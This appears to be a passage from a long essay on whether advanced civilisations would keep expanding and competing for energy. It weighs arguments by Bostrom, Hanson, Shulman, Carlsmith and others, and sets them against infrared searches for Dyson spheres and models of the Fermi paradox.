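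Whether expansion would take too much energy depends largely on which civilisation is expanding. One fusion probe would carry 9 × 10²⁰ joules at launch, nearly a year and a half of humanity's energy use at the 2021 rate. For us, Ćirković is clearly right that expansion would take a lot of resources. But his argument concerns civilisations that already command a star's energy, and for them the energy needed could be trivial if Armstrong and Sandberg's machines work. His colonial comparison is a poor guide because Spain had to keep sending ships and soldiers, whereas a self-replicating probe needs no supplies after launch. The estimate leaves out losses other than energy, such as the loss of Mercury to anyone who values it.

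Even if expansion takes few resources, it is worthwhile only if somebody benefits. A fusion probe would take about three million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and its first message home would take another 2.5 million. We know of no practical way to send a galaxy's energy back. Settling distant galaxies would therefore do very little for people at home except protect them from possible rivals. Almost all the benefit would go to the new people living there, so on the total view the launch would be worth far more than the resources it used, but on a strict person-affecting view it would be close to pointless.

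### Would people with unlimited pleasure want power?

People might stop wanting power if they found an easier way to be happy. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2007) suggests that intelligent aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blowing themselves up. He starts from the fact that evolved creatures pursue signs of reproductive success, such as sweet food and attractive partners, rather than reproductive success itself. Technology can produce these signs without the real thing, as soft drinks do for fruit and television does for friends. Enjoying a film about colonising a galaxy is much easier than colonising one, and the technology improves faster than people's resistance to it.

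Miller calls this the Great Temptation and thinks most intelligent species slowly die out because they spend more on pleasure and less on children. His evidence is thin. He notes that inventors around 1900 produced cars and aeroplanes, while the companies that received the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Canon and Intel, and he concludes that most invention now concerns virtual entertainment. But those companies also made computers and cameras for scientists and factories. Low birth rates fit his account somewhat better, although people often have few children for reasons unrelated to entertainment, such as the cost of housing.

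Miller describes the result as a disaster, but a hedonist need not agree. The pleasure of a good game is real pleasure, even if it does nothing for the player's reproductive success. If future people's happiness counts, a hedonist should still regret that the players have no successors. Someone who thinks that knowledge or real friendship matters in itself has another reason to object.

Direct pleasure could satisfy existing people with very little energy, and so end most people's interest in acquiring more power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all the brains now alive use less than 1 per cent of humanity's energy. But direct pleasure would also give anyone who wants as much total happiness as possible their strongest reason yet to acquire power, because it lowers c₀. If a happy life took 20 watts instead of the roughly 2,400 in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, each watt captured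 from the Sun would support about 120 times as many happy people.

*The transcension hypothesis*, by the futurist John Smart, predicts that every sufficiently advanced civilisation will turn inwards. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), he explains that civilisations would move into ever smaller and denser environments, with richer simulations and feelings, until they lived in something like a black hole. There they might be able to meet others that had done the same. He thinks that although much of evolution is unpredictable, this could be a law of development, much as genetically identical twins grow up alike.

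The comparison with twins does little to support a universal law. Twins grow alike because they share genes that selection has refined over many generations, and nobody has identified anything comparable that all civilisations share. Smart is right that computers have become smaller and denser, but people have responded by building far more of them, and data centres now use more electricity than ever. If civilisations followed the same pattern, they could become denser and still want more energy.

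A civilisation devoted to pleasure would also need some power to protect itself. If its yearly chance of being destroyed is p, it can expect to last about 1/p years. Halving a yearly risk of one in a million would therefore add about a million expected years of happiness, for its members if they live that long or for their successors. Even people who have no use for greater comfort would have reason to want that. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation with only a few stars remains vulnerable to exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, and that one in a single galaxy remains vulnerable to war. Shelters, spare copies of important machines and telescopes that look for asteroids would provide some protection without expansion. How much more power the civilisation would need depends mainly on whether it has rivals.

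### Would everyone make the same choice?

A civilisation might expand even if nearly everyone in it preferred games to settling other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg object that predicting otherwise assumes a "uniformity of motive". They point to human groups that would probably launch probes if they could: total utilitarians, space enthusiasts and some religious movements. Others might leave to escape oppression or the law. If a civilisation had 1,000 such groups, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expand, the probability that none would try would be only 0.7 per cent.

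A small group could also collect enough energy for the whole fission programme in about 56 years, using a millionth of the energy from the mirrors around the Sun. Miller accepts that people differ in this way. He expects lineages with more self-control to resist the Great Temptation and "inherit the earth", so a loss of interest in power might last only until the people who lost interest had died out.

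But the groups' choices might not be independent. They would share a culture, and a technology pleasant enough to win over most people might win over nearly everyone. Ćirković could reply that a singleton would forbid launches. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government determined to stop anyone from escaping might send its own probes first, to police the universe. The civilisation would then expand even though its rulers had no use for the territory.

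Controlling the launchers at home would be simpler, but it might not be easy. Launching one fission probe would take more energy than humanity used in 2021, but a civilisation with the Sun's output would produce that much in about eight millionths of a second, so inspectors could easily miss it. To be sure nobody left, a government would have to watch its citizens very closely, and might become the totalitarian state that Ćirković hoped to avoid by staying at home.

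## Would a civilisation that spends on happiness be overtaken by one that does not?

A civilisation with all the power it needs to live well might still lose out to a neighbour that spends nothing on living well and puts everything into growth. How much it loses depends on how long the two can compete. Suppose that one grows by 1 per cent a year and the other, which spends slightly more on festivals and holidays, by 0.99 per cent. If they start out equal and growth compounds continuously, then after t years the first is larger by a factor of

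e^((0.0100 − 0.0099) × t)

The ratio between the two civilisations is only 1.01 after a century, but 2.7 after 10,000 years and 22,000 after 100,000. So a difference in growth too small to notice in a lifetime could eventually leave the happier civilisation with almost nothing by comparison.

Neither civilisation could grow for that long, because the speed of light would end 1 per cent growth after about 4,400 years. But the same arithmetic applies to shares of a fixed total, as long as resources can pass from one group to the other. If two groups start with equal shares of a planet and the ratio between their shares grows by 0.01 per cent a year, that ratio also reaches 22,000 after 100,000 years.

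### Bostrom's two futures without enjoyment

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that competition of this kind could remove everything we care about while intelligence and technology continue to advance. Bostrom rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to good things so far and we can trust it to continue doing so. Evolution's record so far is weak evidence for that view, because even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, we would still find ourselves on one where it survived.

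In Bostrom's first scenario, people copy their minds into computers by scanning and simulating their brains. The copies then buy arithmetic from one specialist program and language from another, and eventually pay a third to make their personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, and are gradually displaced by minds that outsource. The result could be an enormously rich economy with nobody conscious left to benefit from it. Bostrom grants that the most efficient bundle of abilities might resemble a human mind, for example if a mathematics program only worked well with a language program built to match it, but he sees no good reason to count on this.

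In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Competition favours minds that do only dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games and friendship disappear because they take up time.

Bostrom argues that our tastes are out of step with what selection now favours, so the fact that people today have plenty of fun and are richer than ever does not count against this argument. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly any man wants that. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, a desire for large families or an aversion to contraception would probably spread through genes or culture. A 1953 study found that the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, averaged nine children per woman.

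Bostrom doubts that high incomes will last either, because digital minds could double their numbers in days. If minds that work all the time doubled every 10 days and minds that take a little leisure doubled every 11, then, starting from equal numbers, there would be ten times as many of the first kind after a year. Each original mind of the first kind would also have about 100 billion copies, so resources would run out, incomes would fall towards subsistence, and no welfare programme could keep up.

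Enjoyment might survive because it is useful for showing off. Dancing well or writing poetry can advertise health, skill or wealth, much as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom has three doubts about this:

- Much of the display in nature serves courtship, and digital minds may reproduce by copying themselves.
- Auditors might be able to inspect a mind and certify its qualities more cheaply, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches.
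- The displays that survive may be worthless. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, for instance, competed for rank by destroying their wealth in public.

These are good reasons not to rely on display, but enjoyment could also survive by being useful in some other way. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers it an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent mind that can model itself would be conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without removing intelligence too. He finds it harder to believe that any such mind would feel pleasure.

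Bostrom also distinguishes two ways that minds that value enjoyment could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or keep what they have while their share of a growing total shrinks towards zero. He regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. This follows if the goal is total welfare. Someone who cares only about people who already exist would have much less to regret, provided the others left those people alone.

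### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent this

Preventing joyless competitors from arising would be very hard. Error-checking could make copies of a mind almost perfectly accurate, but minds also change as they learn and combine with others. Some people today would copy themselves many times and give up their leisure if they gained from it. Bostrom thinks a society rigid enough to rule all this out would itself be undesirable.

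He prefers to change the economic incentives. Suppose that outsourced minds and whole minds start with equal wealth, but the wealth of outsourced minds grows by 10 per cent a year and that of whole minds by 8 per cent. If a government transfers one percentage point of growth from the first group to the second, the wealth of both grows by 9 per cent and neither displaces the other. The economy can still outsource the tasks for which outsourcing helps most.

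Those who value enjoyment could instead pay for it themselves, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. More productive rivals might rob them, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour productivity. Their own values might also drift over a very long time. And even if a million people all want enjoyment to survive into the far future, each can do so little about it that they may spend the money on something else.

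A single country could not solve the problem with taxes, because countries without such taxes would outgrow it. If it foresaw this, it might abandon the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process. This could be a democratic world government or a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. Assadi later listed a world government as one of three conditions that could relieve the pressure to compete.

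Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is likely, and he admits that a singleton could turn into a permanent tyranny. A singleton might still have rivals, too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton on Earth might fear competition from aliens. It might then rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals.

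Bostrom claims that only a singleton could keep a civilisation that spends on happiness from being overtaken. This claim also assumes that a faster-growing rival has enough time to pull far ahead, and that it can then use its lead to take resources others would have used. Neither assumption is obviously true in space.

### What selection favours at a frontier in space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds", small spacecraft that land near a star, build a colony there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first owns the star. Colonies differ in what they value and can act as they like. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose way of life lets them advance fastest without dying out.

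Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey on average. Let x be the distance to the next colony and T the time from one landing to the next. Colonists at the edge have the highest average speed, x/T, for which

N/A ≥ 1

At that speed, N equals A, so on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. If two survived on average, the colony could have launched its seeds earlier or aimed them further and still have founded a new colony.

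Suppose a seed takes 20 years to travel 10 light-years and one in 1,024 survives. A new colony has the resources for one seed and doubles them every year. After ten years it can launch 1,024 seeds, so its line of colonies advances 10 light-years every 30 years. A colony that wants to spend half its final wealth on living well needs one more doubling, so its line takes 31 years to advance the same distance, which is only about 3 per cent slower. After 30,000 years, the first line is 10,000 light-years from home. The second is about 320 light-years behind, and others already own the stars it reaches.

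Colonists at the edge would use enormous resources to gain small advantages. If the danger per light-year is constant, making seeds twice as hard to destroy reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. For example, if it would take a trillion ordinary seeds to produce one survivor, it would take only a million tougher ones, so it would be worth putting up to a million times as many resources into each.

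Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and then move on, because collecting most of a star's light or mining the star itself would take too long. Those who fall behind have inherited the same values, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to enjoy what is left.

Much would therefore remain for anyone willing to use it slowly. A correspondent suggested to Hanson that some colonists would mutate into "squatters" and settle behind the frontier. In an e-mail, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) called this plausible and said that he had not modelled it. In the paper he allows for slower waves of colonists with different values. A wave travelling at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume, since 0.79³ is about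 0.49. A civilisation that cared about happiness could fall behind the first wave and still gain many stars, though not the resources that the first wave had burned.

The colonists might avoid the waste by agreeing to travel more slowly. In another e-mail, Hanson argued that this would be hard to enforce, because the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead would rise roughly exponentially with the lead. Bostrom proposes building obedience to a singleton's laws into every probe, and delaying space settlement until this can be done reliably. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also thinks that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

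### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation devoted to welfare could compete almost perfectly even without such coordination. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. According to Shulman, the Eudaimonians can expand in the same way as the Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start spending on welfare.

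Until then, the only extra thing they carry is the instruction to do so. Any self-replicating probe would need guidance software, maps of the sky and a huge library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about welfare might add one part in a billion to this, and could be as simple as an order to obey later messages from home. Data would also be a small part of the probe's mass compared with its fuel, shielding and machinery. Shulman therefore guesses that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and, at close to light speed, arrive about four days later. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would affect arrival times far more.

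The reachable universe extends only some billions of light-years, so the race ends while this delay is still negligible. In a race without end, the delay would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead, and would have surrounded the Eudaimonians and taken nearly everything.

The Eudaimonians would also have to avoid turning into Locusts on the way. Shulman argues that digital information is much easier to preserve than genes, because machines can compare several copies and correct errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that two of them are wrong there is about three in a trillion.

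Finally, the Eudaimonians would waste some resources but not most of them. Locusts left behind the frontier might dismantle planetary systems to build rockets with a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that helped the leaders travel very slightly faster. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would copy any such project that noticeably increased their speed, since it would win them more galaxies to use later. As fewer unclaimed galaxies remained, speed would matter less, and they would have no reason to use up the last ones for speed. Shulman thinks that if the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

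The plan lets the Eudaimonians compete only if they postpone almost all their spending on happiness, possibly for billions of years. If the civilisations start 10 light-years apart, each has a head start of up to 10 light-years towards the galaxies on its own side. Travelling one part in a billion more slowly would lose that head start over 10 billion light-years. Random differences in launch dates and travel times would make this threshold less exact, but a civilisation that travelled 3 per cent more slowly, like the colonists who spent half their wealth on living well, would lose nearly all the distant galaxies.

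### Could the Eudaimonians keep to the plan?

Hanson broadly agreed in a comment on Shulman's argument. He accepted that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the resources left unburned, if it competed as hard as everyone else until it had fallen too far behind to affect the frontier. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

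Another reader pointed out that even so, a probe with slightly different goals might arise at the frontier and outdo the rest. Shulman and Bostrom have a good answer to this if the difference comes from a copying error, but a much weaker one if it comes from learning. A third reader thought it bizarre to dictate values to beings who will live billions of years from now and will know better than we do what they want. But giving the settlers more freedom to revise their values makes the problem harder, because competition then has more variety to select from. An order to obey later messages would help if we launched the probes knowing too little, because a message travels at the speed of light and can catch up with a slower probe. However, a message sent one year after a probe that travels at 99.9 per cent of light speed would take about 1,000 years to reach it.

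Readers also asked whether anyone would pay for such probes. Shulman thought a project to spread happiness would attract more support than one to spread replicators for their own sake. He also thought nearby settlements could send back knowledge or resources. He suggested that a slow ship within the galaxy could bring back a mass comparable to Jupiter's over millions of years, using a moderate fraction of that mass as fuel.

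The settlers would then have to defend what they had won. If attack were easy, everyone might have to spend all their resources on weapons to survive. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large, and that settlers under threat could use their resources quickly. They would lose the far greater amount of computing they might get by waiting for a colder universe, but they would still get some happiness from their stars.

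The expansion itself might also cause suffering. One reader worried that a probe running out of energy might feel something like starvation, and that settlers might create suffering minds for entertainment. Shulman thought that probes and factories would devote too little of their mass to computing for their feelings to outweigh those of the people who came later, and the reader conceded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic. But the Center on Long-Term Risk puts the probability that settling space would increase total suffering at about 70 per cent, partly because future civilisations might simulate wild animals or wars in such detail that the simulated creatures felt pain. That estimate doesn't count happiness, so it does not imply that the expansion would be bad overall. Still, winning the race would not guarantee the Eudaimonians the future they wanted.

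### When copying a ruthless rival fails

Carlsmith separates races that everyone would prefer to avoid from races in which one side wants to burn resources for its own sake. Suppose two civilisations own 50 stars each and compete for another 100. They can burn stars to send more or faster probes, and each gets a share of the new stars in proportion to how many it has burned. Each civilisation wants to end up with as many stars as possible, unless it is the Locusts, a civilisation that burns everything.

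| Contest | Stars each side burns | Stars each side ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Two thrifty civilisations with an agreement | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Two thrifty civilisations without one | 25 and 25 | 75 and 75 |
| A thrifty civilisation against Locusts | 21 and 50 | 59 and 71 |

An agreement helps both thrifty civilisations, so they have good reason to look for a way to enforce one. The Locusts have no reason to sign. Against the Locusts, a thrifty civilisation could keep pace by burning all 50 of its stars, but it would then end up with only 50. If this is the last round, it does better by accepting a smaller share of the new stars. If there are more rounds to come, it may have to burn more now to keep up.

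Whether a civilisation wins more by using more energy depends on physics. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, a probe falls 10 million light-years behind a beam of light over a journey of 10 billion light-years (ignoring the expansion of space). With a thousand times as much energy, it would fall only 10 light-years behind. A close race could therefore raise the energy used per probe enormously, but the competitors would soon have hardly any speed left to gain. Dust might stop them from going faster long before that, because it destroys a larger share of the fastest probes.

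Carlsmith lists other ways decent values could handicap a civilisation. It might refuse to lie or break treaties. It might be unwilling to accept tyranny or suffering, even temporarily, when the most effective strategy involves them. It might have fragile biological people to protect, and its rivals might move first because they did not stop to think. Shulman's argument works best for a civilisation that cares only about final results and will do whatever the Locusts do.

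Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require preventing people from creating minds with Locust-like values, or at least keeping such minds from becoming powerful. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. Controls strong enough to work could also bring stagnation or totalitarian rule.

### Which kind of contest will the future be?

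Shulman's race begins only when somebody is ready to launch probes, and competition at home will already have helped to decide who that is. Growth at home compounds. If the fastest rival and a happier one start with equal resources, and the happier one's growth rate is lower by a fraction k, then by the time the fastest has multiplied its resources by F, it will be F^k times as large as the happier one, however long that takes. For growth from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output, F would be about 1.9 × 10¹³.

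| Reduction in the growth rate | Rival's lead when it uses the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.4 times |
| 10 per cent | 21 times |
| 50 per cent | 4.4 million times |

A civilisation could therefore spend a little on happiness throughout this period, but not a lot, without falling far behind. The growth rates of 1 and 0.99 per cent, which led to such an extreme result after 100,000 years, would produce only the smallest of these gaps. The danger is greater if the Solar System fills up and digital minds keep competing for shares of it. Bostrom's scenarios fit that situation best, and Shulman's reply does not address it, because the minds that valued happiness might have disappeared before the first launch.

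Once settlement begins, the scope for selection depends largely on the length of each journey. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes short hops, which give selection many generations in which to act. At 10 light-years per hop, crossing 10 billion light-years would take a billion generations. With the direct launches that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, a civilisation could claim its reachable universe in very few generations. *Space races* draws this contrast, but notes that the direct plan was not designed for speed and that competition within the civilisation might change it. If direct launches work, Shulman's description fits this stage well.

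Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, the outcome depends mainly on defence. If owners can defend what they have with few resources, their shares stay fixed and the Eudaimonians can at last spend freely on happiness. If they can't, the compounding contest starts again and could continue for trillions of years, with no end point to wait for. The distances between galaxies favour defenders, since an attacker would have to bring an army millions of light-years or build one on arrival. But a rival that had spent everything on weapons might be only one star away, and Carlsmith doesn't share the confidence of people who tell him that defenders would have the advantage in space.

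## What does the absence of visible alien civilisations show?

If civilisations elsewhere had already run races like Shulman's, astronomers might be able to see the results. So far they have found none. The physicist Enrico Fermi once asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?", and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox. As an argument about motives, it consists of four claims that cannot all be true:

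- Many civilisations arose in our galaxy long before ours.
- At least some of them kept gathering energy and territory for as long as they could.
- Any civilisation that did so would by now be visible from Earth, or already here.
- We see no such civilisation.

We may see no alien civilisations because any that existed lost interest in power and stopped expanding. But we would also see none if there had never been any alien civilisations, or if their expansion were hard to see.

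There has been plenty of time for alien civilisations to settle the galaxy. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) reports estimates that settling all of it would take between 1 million and 100 million years. It also cites a calculation that the median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth. A civilisation with that head start could have settled the galaxy 19 times over, even at the slowest estimate.

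The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that we are therefore alone in the galaxy. If he was right about how quickly settlers spread, most other galaxies should be either full or empty. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues add that travelling to another star looks easier than capturing all the light of one's own. Our most distant probes would have to go a few thousand times further to reach the nearest star, while our solar panels would have to cover about 10¹⁷ times as much area to enclose the Sun.

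### Searching for waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that surround their star with structures, now called Dyson spheres, to capture its light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an earlier paper in the same series, explains that a civilisation has to get rid of energy as fast as it takes it in. Most of it would leave as heat. Structures at about room temperature would glow mainly in the mid-infrared, which NASA's WISE satellite mapped across the whole sky in 2010. This method can find civilisations that don't want to contact anyone.

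Griffith and colleagues used the WISE data to look for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies, in a survey known as G-HAT. The only earlier search of this kind in a refereed journal had covered 163 galaxies. Griffith's team found no galaxy in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into waste heat, and only 50 where it could be turning more than 50 per cent. They thought the infrared glow from these 50 was probably natural, since dust around young stars also glows in the infrared. Later in 2015, the astronomer Michael Garrett compared the radio and infrared brightness of 93 of the survey's little-studied candidates and concluded that the glow from nearly all of them was natural too.

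These limits still allow for enormous civilisations. The survey would not have ruled out one that used 40 per cent of its galaxy's light, which would be about 20 billion trillion times humanity's energy use if the galaxy emits 10³⁶ watts, Sagan's figure. The survey could also have missed a civilisation whose waste heat was much colder than 100 kelvin (−173 °C).

A search of individual stars can detect much smaller civilisations. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues looked for partial Dyson spheres among about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years (*Project Hephaistos*, 2024). They compared the stars with models in which structures capture at least 10 per cent of a star's light. For a star like the Sun, 10 per cent is still about 2 trillion times the power humanity uses.

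WISE had detected only about 320,000 of these stars at both wavelengths where the heat should be clearest, and about 11,000 of those fitted a model well. A neural network then discarded stars in glowing dust clouds, and further checks removed young stars, probable double stars and weak signals. That left 368, which Suazo and colleagues inspected by eye. In most cases, light from a neighbouring object had blended with the star's. Seven candidates remained, all small, dim stars called red dwarfs.

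In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) later added three red dwarfs with weaker signals. Apart from the extra infrared light, all ten seemed to be ordinary stars. However, WISE's images are so blurred that a dusty galaxy far behind a star can seem to be part of it. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) had already found radio sources close to three of the original seven stars and suggested that such galaxies could explain all seven. If these galaxies are as common as they estimated, about 140 of the 5 million stars would have one within an arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) by chance.

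Sharper observations have supported this explanation. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) showed that the infrared light attributed to candidate G comes from a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in 2025, and *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere matching the earlier data would have been less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the remaining candidates against older images.

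| Candidate | Evidence of a background object, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images show a galaxy beside each star |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy more than five arcseconds away |
| B and C | Older images show a faint object where the infrared light is coming from |
| A | A radio source lies almost exactly behind the star |
| F, H and J | Marginal signs |
| I | No obvious sign |

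Candidate I is one of the three later additions, and its signal was too weak to meet the original standard.

Even if every candidate turns out to be natural, Dyson spheres could still be numerous. The search would have rejected a real one that lay close to another infrared source, for example. An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars set upper limits on how many have partial Dyson spheres, the strictest being about 1 in 100,000. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so even that limit would allow a million partial Dyson spheres.

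### Why one exception is enough

Even if nearly all civilisations decided that they had enough power, a single exception could still fill the galaxy. Ćirković therefore prefers explanations of the Fermi paradox that rely on a few shared causes, such as a burst of gamma rays that sterilises much of the galaxy at once. An explanation that requires thousands of unconnected civilisations to make the same decision is much weaker.

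Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, extends this reasoning to the whole universe. His model assumes that:

- self-replicating probes can travel between galaxies at a large fraction of the speed of light
- civilisations that send them out appear at random places, at a rate the user of the model chooses
- they spread in every direction until they meet one another
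- they take control of as much matter as they can and convert some of it into energy.

Olson accepts that most civilisations might turn inwards. But one working probe is enough to start an expansion, so he thinks the few that choose to expand would end up with nearly all the universe's resources. He has to assume that expanding civilisations are rare to fit what astronomers observe. He notes that, ironically, his model works better the more civilisations stay at home, because the rare expanders can then spread over vast distances before they meet.

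We might not see such a civilisation coming. Suppose that it starts D light-years away, its probes travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, and it takes T years after reaching a place to change it visibly. Ignoring the expansion of space, we could see it for

D × (1/v − 1) − T

years before its probes reached us. If it starts a billion light-years away and makes changes at once, we would have a billion years of warning at half the speed of light, but only about 10 million at 99 per cent. If it also waited more than 10 million years before doing anything visible, we would have no warning at all. The empty sky is therefore much better evidence against slow expansion than against very fast expansion.

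### Loud aliens and humanity's early arrival

There is also a selection effect, because if expanding civilisations prevent new ones from arising where they are, any newcomer will find itself somewhere they have not yet reached. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect in what is now called the "grabby aliens" model. In the model, "loud" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and keep others from arising there, while "quiet" ones are much harder to see.

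The model assumes that life must get through n very unlikely steps, or "hard steps", to reach humanity's level. The chance that it has done so by time t then rises in proportion to tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since some planets may stay habitable for far longer than the Earth, Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that loud civilisations will fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, so any civilisation like ours has to appear before then.

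They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. To estimate how often loud civilisations appear, they assume that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations arise. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see none. On these assumptions:

- loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume
- each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies
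- we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

These figures are not independent evidence that civilisations expand, because the model assumes that some do. The model interprets the empty sky as a sign that they expand fast, but it could equally be a sign that they do not exist. Someone who thinks there were only one or two hard steps, and that the planets of small, long-lived stars are barren, would not be surprised by when humanity appeared and would not need the deadline to explain it.

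The model does bear on motives. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, the number of quiet ones depends on how often they become loud. For example, if there were one loud civilisation per million galaxies and one quiet civilisation in 10,000 became loud, there would be 10,000 quiet ones per million galaxies, or one per hundred galaxies. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the chance of becoming loud must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's whole history. So on their model, either civilisations are very rare or almost none of them ever expands.

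### Could limits to growth explain the silence?

In 2009 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox. They argued that the paradox assumes rapid (for example, exponential) growth, which may be impossible to sustain on the scale of a galaxy. If so, there may be other civilisations that have grown slowly, or that expanded quickly and collapsed. A civilisation might want to keep growing and be unable to, so this explanation does not require civilisations to be content with what they have.

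Slow growth alone would not explain the absence, though. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, settlers could cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 10 million years. Going from one star to 100 billion in that time requires average growth of only 0.00025 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 270,000 years. Such slow growth seems sustainable with so much unused material. The solution therefore depends mostly on collapse, or on something that stops expansion altogether.

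Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested a mechanism in 2022. They start from research on cities, which finds that wealth and innovation rise faster than population, roughly in proportion to its 1.15th power. If a civilisation's growth rate rose with its size in a similar way, it would head towards infinite size in a finite time. From an initial rate r, that time is

1 / (0.15 × r)

or about 670 years if r is 1 per cent a year. Since infinite growth is impossible, the civilisation would have to keep avoiding collapse through new inventions, and would need them ever more often. Wong and Bartlett think it would eventually either burn out or decide to put stability and well-being ahead of growth. They call this decision a "homeostatic awakening", and it comes close to the view that power is worth having only for welfare.

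So far, however, the world has not behaved like one of these cities. Growth in its energy use has slowed over the past half-century instead of speeding up. A change of heart also has the weakness Ćirković describes, because every surviving civilisation would have to go through it and none could later reverse it.

### What an empty sky can rule out

Suppose that N civilisations have existed close enough and early enough for us to see them, and that each had an independent probability p of expanding visibly. The chance that we would see none is

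(1 − p)ᴺ

| Number of civilisations (N) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
| 1 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Suppose there have been N other civilisations, each with a probability p of expanding visibly. For large N, the chance of seeing none of them falls below 5 per cent once N × p exceeds about 3. The absence of visible civilisations therefore limits the product N × p, but not N or p separately. If there have been 1,000 civilisations, it is strong evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 expand visibly, but if there have been none, it is no evidence about p.

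How much we should learn about motives therefore depends on what we already believed about numbers. Suppose that we think N is either 0 or 1,000, and that p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. Looking at the empty sky should then change our view as follows:

| Prior probability that N is 1,000 | Probability that p is 0.0001, before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 52 per cent |
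| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |

Only someone who was already confident that civilisations are common should conclude that they very rarely expand. We have little basis for such confidence, because nobody knows how likely life is to begin, or to become intelligent once it has. When Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord accounted for the full range of this uncertainty in 2018, they found a substantial probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

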